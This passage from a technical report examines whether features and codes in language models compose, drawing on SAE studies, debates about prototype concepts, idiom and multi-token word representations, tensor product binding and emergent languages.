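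Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this second kind of stability in Gemma-2-2B. They removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Many of the features came from a test of editing facts about cities, such as which country Paris is in. In one type of SAE, removing a feature changed the scores in nearly the same direction every time for only 5 of the 7,715 features with enough data. In two other types, the figures were 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750.

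The standard is strict because, as Hoang and colleagues note, removing a feature for France might favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another, and both changes could make sense. Still, their results show that a feature's effect in one prompt is a poor predictor of its exact effect in another, even if its effects add neatly to those of other features in both.

### Building interactions into the dictionary

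Instead of measuring interactions after training an SAE, one can let the dictionary represent them. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but give the decoder terms for features that are active together. In simplified form, and leaving out similar terms for triples, the rebuilt activation is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\, d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is a direction that appears only when features $i$ and $j$ are both active. Their main example is a feature for "star" and one for "coffee" or "tea", whose product helps to rebuild the activation for "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE would need a separate feature for the company, or would have to treat it as a star that happens to be near some coffee.

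A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. In GPT-2 Small, giving each pair its own direction would take over 100 billion numbers. PolySAE instead compresses the features' strengths into a few dozen shared values before multiplying them, which adds about 3% to the size of the SAE. Across four language models and three types of SAE, PolySAE improved the average score for classifying texts from a single feature by about 8 percentage points, with similar reconstruction error.

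Koromilas and colleagues also argue that the pairwise terms capture composition, not just which features often occur together. The size of a pair's term had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together. This rules out a simple count of joint appearances, but random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. A language model scored 70,000 pairs for how well the combination matched its parts, and 12% were highly interpretable. That figure is hard to judge without the same scores for random pairs.

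Their steering experiment is more direct. They added the directions of two features to GPT-2's activations and checked whether this made a related word more likely. With "Canada" and "oil", PolySAE's directions produced mentions of the Keystone XL pipeline, while those of an ordinary SAE produced mentions of the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE did better for 21 of 27 concepts. But they added only the single-feature directions, $d_i + d_j$, and left out the pairwise direction $d_{ij}$. The result suggests that training with pairwise terms gives better single-feature directions, but it doesn't test the pairwise terms themselves.

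PolySAE's terms also describe how features combine to rebuild one activation, whereas the interactions that Ma and colleagues measured arise in later layers. A PolySAE could rebuild the activation for "Starbucks" perfectly without showing how "star" and "coffee" jointly affect the model's prediction of the next word.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) instead trains a crosscoder to have fewer interactions between its features. A crosscoder is like an SAE but uses one set of features for several layers. During training, the researchers penalized it whenever more than one feature contributed much to the same neuron. In the middle layer of a small story-writing model, they then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron. This preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for a crosscoder trained without the penalty. A much stronger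 penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction. Features trained this way should combine more predictably, but because training rewarded low interaction, their low interaction is weaker evidence that the model itself uses them as separate parts.

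## Does failing to compose show that a code is not real?

Several of the codes tested so far did badly in combination. Sums of steering directions produced broken text, and many SAE features for a noun switched off after an adjective. One might conclude that these codes never represented anything, by this argument:

1. A concept makes the same contribution in every new combination.
2. This code did not make the same contribution in a new combination.
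3. So this code is not a concept.
4. Only concepts are real representations.
5. So this code is not a real representation.

The claim that only concepts are real representations is false as this report uses the words, because a fuel gauge represents the fuel level but doesn't combine with other representations. The earlier steps in the argument are harder to assess, and philosophers and psychologists debated a version of them long before anyone applied it to AI models.

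### The pet fish

In the 1970s, many psychologists came to think that concepts are *prototypes*, sets of properties that members of a category typically have. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin because it has more of these properties. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore rejected this view in *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996). They argued that concepts must compose because people can think endlessly many new thoughts. Prototypes don't compose, so they concluded that concepts can't be prototypes. They considered this "as near to certain as anything in cognitive science ever gets".

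They point out that a goldfish is a poorish example of both a pet and a fish, but quite a good example of a pet fish. In *Typicality and Compositionality*, Hampton and Jönsson trace the problem to a 1981 article by Osherson and Smith, who used a guppy as their example. Suppose the guppy scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish. A common rule for "and" takes the lower score, so the guppy would score 0.4 as a pet fish, while people might give it 0.9.

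Changing the rule for combining the scores wouldn't help. Osherson and Smith also imagined a figure halfway between a circle and a square, which is an equally good example of each. It is a much better example of a round square than of a round circle. But a rule that uses only the figure's scores for "round" and for the noun has the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same answer.

This argument excludes rules that combine scores, but a rule could also use the noun to change how the adjective applies. Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee proposed this in *Prototype theory and compositionality* (1995). A striped apple is a poor example of a striped thing compared with a zebra, but it may be very striped for an apple. If a zebra scores 1 for stripes and apples range from 0 to 0.3, an apple that scores 0.27 is 0.9 striped for an apple. Fodor replied that we know which things to compare only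 because we already know that striped apples are things that are both striped and apples, so rescaling presupposes composition and can't explain it. That may be a good objection to a theory of how thought is possible, but it matters less for testing codes, where a rule that predicts the effect of "striped" on each new noun would be useful even if it presupposes composition.

James Hampton's experiments suggest that people use more than the two parts to understand a combined concept. He asked people to describe categories such as sports, games, and sports that are also games. The importance of a property for the combined category was roughly a weighted average of its importance for the two parts. But people also said that pet birds live in cages, which neither pets nor birds typically do. And when properties conflicted, as with warm, cuddly pets and cold, slimy fish, people had to drop one.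 Hampton and Jönsson conclude that the content of a combined concept depends on general knowledge as well as on its parts and how they combine. They accept that this isn't strictly compositional but argue that it can still explain how people form new thoughts.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz weakened the requirement instead. On his view, concepts must be able to combine compositionally, but people needn't combine them that way when they remember something better. For example, most of us can think about pet fish by remembering some, but we have to work out what a pet walrus would be like from our concepts of pets and walruses, because we have no memories of one.

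If Hampton or Prinz is right, a real concept can fail the test on familiar combinations. A language model's code for "fish" might lose its association with chips when the word follows "pet", because the model has stored information about pet fish. Prinz's view also suggests favoring test combinations about which the model has little stored information.

### Contents stored whole

"A piece of cake" means something easy, but nobody could work that out from "piece" and "cake". In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) gave Gemma 2-2B the sentence "That was a piece of cake" and versions with one word replaced, such as "slice" for "piece", then compared their last-token activations with that of "That was easy". By layer 4, the idiom had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to "That was easy", while the altered versions stayed below about 0.45. Some attention heads were active for many idioms, but each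 idiom used its own direction in the space where these heads match tokens. So the model doesn't seem to have one general code that turns literal phrases into figurative ones.

Many ordinary words are like idioms for a language model, because the meanings of their tokens don't combine into the meaning of the word. Llama-2-7B, an open Meta model, receives "northeastern" as the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and "patrolling" as "pat" and "rolling". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict, from the activation at a position, the token there and the tokens just before it. The probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. They infer that the model overwrites the pieces while it forms a representation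 of the whole, and that it has an *implicit vocabulary* of such wholes.

They then tried to list this vocabulary by searching text for sequences that show the erasure. They recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 45% of these were multi-token words or names. But the search found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were multi-token words or names. Erasure is therefore some evidence that stored wholes exist, but it is a poor way to find them.

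Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model's codes for multi-token words work as units. They took the activation at a word's last token and used it to replace a single token's embedding in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out the complete word up to 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For about 23% of the words, no layer's activation worked. They also added vectors of this kind to the vocabulary without changing the model's weights, and its predictions on Wikipedia text stayed as good or improved slightly. These codes can't be predicted from their pieces, but they combine well with the words around them.

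The model also appears to use its representations of whole words and names. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads that copy a whole word or name at once, and others that copy one token at a time. Disabling the whole-word heads in Llama-2-7B damaged translation and the naming of synonyms and antonyms, but not the copying of nonsense. Disabling the token-by-token heads ruined the copying of nonsense, and the model paraphrased a sentence when asked to copy it.

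Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, argue that the model does not look these wholes up. They split words that normally have a single token, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and compared the activation late in Llama-2-7B with the one for the intact word. Attention in layer 1 carries a weak signal from the earlier piece, and that layer's MLP block combines it with the last piece. As they raised the block's output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They take the lack of a sudden step as evidence that the model does not retrieve a stored entry. This doesn't seem to follow, because the effect of a vector retrieved from a table would also grow gradually if its strength were raised in the same way.

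The dispute about how the model gets from "pat" and "rolling" to "patrolling" doesn't change the result of the composition test. In any case, knowing what "pat" does elsewhere won't help predict the meaning of "patrolling". So "pat" would fail the test, but "patrolling" would probably pass if tested in new sentences. A lookup entry can therefore be a real representation of its one content, and even a concept, if the model can combine the entry as a unit with other things.

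### Parts that contribute differently to different wholes

Whether "small" makes a stable contribution depends on how one measures it. A small elephant is much bigger than a large mouse, so "small" can't subtract a fixed number of kilograms. Suppose it multiplies the typical weight by 0.4. Then a small elephant weighs 2,000 kg instead of 5,000, and a small mouse weighs 8 grams instead of 20. The difference is 3,000 kg in one case and 12 grams in the other, but the ratio is the same. If a model stored the logarithm of weight, "small" would add the same vector to both.

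"Fake" is less consistent. A fake gun is usually not a gun, but people tend to agree that a counterfeit watch is still a watch. The problem also goes beyond a few odd adjectives. The dissertation *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs* points out that a stone lion isn't a living lion. In *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) used people's ratings of 798 adjective-noun pairs, with questions such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" People gave similar answers even for many of the 180 pairs that never occur in C4, a very large collection of web text.

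The language models might have judged the new pairs by analogy, without composing anything. For example, if a counterfeit watch is a watch, and a scarf is an accessory like a watch, then a counterfeit scarf is probably a scarf. Ross and colleagues wrote a program that draws such analogies from the ratings of similar pairs. On the 180 new pairs, the distance between the program's predictions and people's ratings (where 0 means identical) was 0.25 at best, compared with 0.17 for the language model Llama 3 70B. The program's errors explained only 12% of the variation in the language model's errors. Ross and colleagues conclude that analogy can't be the whole explanation and that the model probably combines the two meanings.

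The program had only 279 known pairs to draw on, far fewer than a person or a large model has, so better analogies might close part of the gap. The language models were also imperfect, matching the spread of people's answers on at most 75% of the pairs in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024). Still, these results are a reason not to reject a code for "fake" just because its effect differs between "gun" and "watch", since the differences may be predictable from the noun.

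Compound nouns vary at least as much. The AI researcher Felix Hill, in *Why composition is DALL-E’s strength, not its weakness*, notes that a wine hangover is a hangover caused by wine, while a college town is a town that has a college. Nothing in the words marks the difference. Most people can guess what a "zoo gun" is, and Hill bets that their guesses would be similar, but he knows of no procedure for predicting how two word meanings will combine. If he is right, a researcher who assumed that "wine" in a compound always means "caused by wine" would wrongly reject the word after testing it on "wine glass".

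### When a sum loses the order

Let "dog" be the vector $(2, 1)$ and "man" be $(1, 3)$, and leave out "bites", which is the same in both sentences. For "dog bites man" the sum is $(3, 4)$, and for "man bites dog" it is also $(3, 4)$. Smolensky's tensor product, which came up in the dispute with Fodor, avoids this by giving each role a vector too. Let the biter be $(1, 0)$ and the bitten $(0, 1)$. The product of a word and a role is a grid that contains each number of the word multiplied by each number of the role, and the sentence is the sum of these grids:

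$$\text{dog} \otimes \text{biter} + \text{man} \otimes \text{bitten} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Man bites dog" gives a different grid:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

To find out who did the biting, one multiplies the grid by $(1, 0)$, which returns the first column.

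The words needn't be visible in the grid. With $(1, 1)$ for the biter and $(1, -1)$ for the bitten, "dog bites man" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and neither column is a word. Multiplying by $(0.5, 0.5)$ still returns $(2, 1)$, the dog. Anyone who tested this code by adding up word vectors would find that it fails, although "dog" supplies the same vector in every role.

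Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for this structure in real models. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They fitted a vector for each word, a vector for each role, and a linear map from the grid to the model's activation. The fit explained at least 90% of the variance in three embedding models and 64% to 74% in three language models.

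A good fit alone is weak evidence here. The word vectors had at least 128 dimensions and the role vectors had 4, which is enough for the map to give each of the 159 possible word-role pairs its own unrelated vector. Such a map would be a lookup table, in which the vector for "chef" as subject has nothing in common with the vector for "chef" as object.

Held-out pairs are a better test. Zhang and McCoy left out every sentence with certain occupations as subject or certain others as object, then predicted the embeddings of those sentences. The unexplained variance rose only from 2.7% to 4.9% on average, whereas a table of unrelated vectors would have no entry for the missing pairs. They also tested small networks that copy or reverse lists of numbers. When they replaced a network's activation with the predicted one, the network gave the right output 94% of the time for lists with a number in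 a position it never occupied in the data used for the fit. They didn't repeat the held-out test on the language models, so the evidence for those is weaker.

A system can also have usable codes but no way to bind them. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP pictures of coloured shapes and had it choose among five descriptions of each. With one object in the picture, CLIP was right 92% of the time on the combinations set aside for the final test. With two objects, it was right 31% of the time, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

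The wrong options explain the second figure quite well. If an image showed a red cube beside a yellow sphere, the right answer might be "red cube", and the wrong ones would include "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two random descriptions. A system that recognised the colours and shapes but not their pairing could usually rule out the random descriptions and guess among the other three, scoring about 33%. CLIP got both the colour and the shape wrong in only 1.5% of its mistakes.

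Lewis and colleagues also built descriptions from words and roles, using a compressed version of the tensor product, and trained them to match CLIP's picture vectors. These descriptions scored 20% on the two-object test. Even a suitable rule for combining the words may not help if the picture vector doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. So CLIP failed at binding in 2022, but that doesn't show it had no code for red.

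### Days of the week

Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and there the usual vector arithmetic fails in a different way. Put Monday at $(1, 0)$ and the other days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Tuesday is then at $(0.62, 0.78)$ and Thursday at $(-0.90, 0.43)$. To complete "Monday is to Tuesday as Thursday is to ...", word-analogy arithmetic adds the difference between Tuesday and Monday to Thursday:

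$$(-0.90, 0.43) + (-0.38, 0.78) = (-1.28, 1.21)$$

The day nearest to this point is still Thursday. But rotating by a seventh of a turn moves every day to the next, including Sunday to Monday. A test that uses fixed offsets would reject this code, even though a single angle is enough to define its rule.

### Languages that networks invent

It would be more damaging for the argument if a code handled new combinations well without composing at all. The best-known evidence comes from languages that networks invent. Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, trained a sender to describe an input with several attributes and a receiver to reconstruct the input from the message. They held out some combinations of attributes and measured how compositional each language was. One of their measures, positional disentanglement, checks whether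 each position in the message is about one attribute:

$$\frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the message, $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$, and $a_1^j$ and $a_2^j$ are the attributes that symbol carries the most and second most information about. $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is the uncertainty about the symbol. The parts code for colours and shapes scores 1 because its first digit gives the colour and its second gives the shape.

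With enough different inputs, the networks could usually communicate about new combinations, but those whose languages had higher scores were no better at it. A higher score did make a language easier for new networks to learn. Andreas had similarly found, in earlier work, that two codes with different tree reconstruction errors did about equally well on held-out pairs.

A low score may only mean that the measure assumed the wrong parts, as this small code for three colours and three shapes shows:

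| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 00 | 12 | 21 |
| Blue | 11 | 20 | 02 |
| Green | 22 | 01 | 10 |

A first digit of 0 occurs with a red circle, a green square and a blue triangle, so by itself it carries no information about colour or shape. The same is true of every other digit in either position, so positional disentanglement is 0. Yet the code follows a simple rule. Red is 00, blue is 11, green is 22, circle is 00, square is 12 and triangle is 21. Each digit of an object's code is the sum of the colour and shape digits in that position, starting again at 0 after 2. Blue plus triangle is 11 + 21, which gives 02. Someone who knew the rule could predict the code for a held-out combination from the others.

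In a related reply in 2023, Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith argued that the invented languages are compositional but vary as human languages do, for example by having several ways to express one meaning, and that existing measures wrongly count this variation as a lack of structure. If they are right, Chaabouni and colleagues showed only that languages can generalise without one rigid kind of composition.

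### A rule for every failure

In all these cases, a defender can say that the code composes under some richer rule, such as one that treats an idiom as a single word or adds roles to the words of a sentence. Semanticists have several such proposals for "fake gun". According to a summary, *Partee (2010): Privative Adjectives*, Partee holds that "fake" stretches the meaning of "gun" to include fake guns, since otherwise it would make no sense to ask whether a gun is real or fake. In *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality*, Del Pinal (2015) divides a noun's meaning into two parts, only one of which determines what the noun applies to. The other part helps interpret phrases like "fake gun".

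Some of these replies are surely correct, but the same reply can be used to defend a lookup artifact, because a suitable rule exists for any code that gives different parts different values. Someone who believed in the shuffled code for colours and shapes could insist that it composes by a rule nobody has found yet, and no experiment could prove them wrong. Hampton and Jönsson see this danger in their own theory, which they warn would no longer make predictions if too much depended on general knowledge.

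The remedy is to choose a simple rule before the test and hold out combinations for it to predict. For the days of the week, one angle covers all 49 combinations of a starting day and a shift of zero to six days, so seeing that Monday goes to Tuesday is enough to predict the other 48. The tensor product did this for the sentences that Zhang and McCoy held out. A rule for "fake" with separate entries for guns, watches and scarves wouldn't qualify, because it predicts nothing about reefs. Partee's and Del Pinal's proposals could qualify if someone used them to predict how people would rate nouns they hadn't yet been asked about. General knowledge could also count if the researcher wrote down the relevant parts beforehand.

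Nobody has a principled limit on how complicated a rule may be, or on how complicated the maps behind activation patches may be. The measure from Elmoznino and colleagues at least penalizes a code for the length of its rule. Researchers could announce a short list of rules, such as a plain sum, a sum of word-role products, and one linear map for all the parts. They should then try the whole list on matched random codes too, since every extra rule gives an artifact another chance to pass.

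How strongly a failure counts against a code depends on how many real concepts would fail the same test. Suppose 97% of artifacts fail, and real concepts fail 10% of the time when the test uses the right rule. A failure then multiplies the odds that the code is a concept by 0.10 / 0.97, or about 0.1. But if half of all real concepts combine by some other rule and always fail this test, the failure rate for real concepts rises to 55%, and a failure multiplies the odds by only 0.57. Failing a test of plain addition is therefore weak evidence unless there is a separate reason to expect addition. Failing the test for every rule on a well-chosen list is much stronger evidence that the code is not a concept, though the code could still represent a single stored content.
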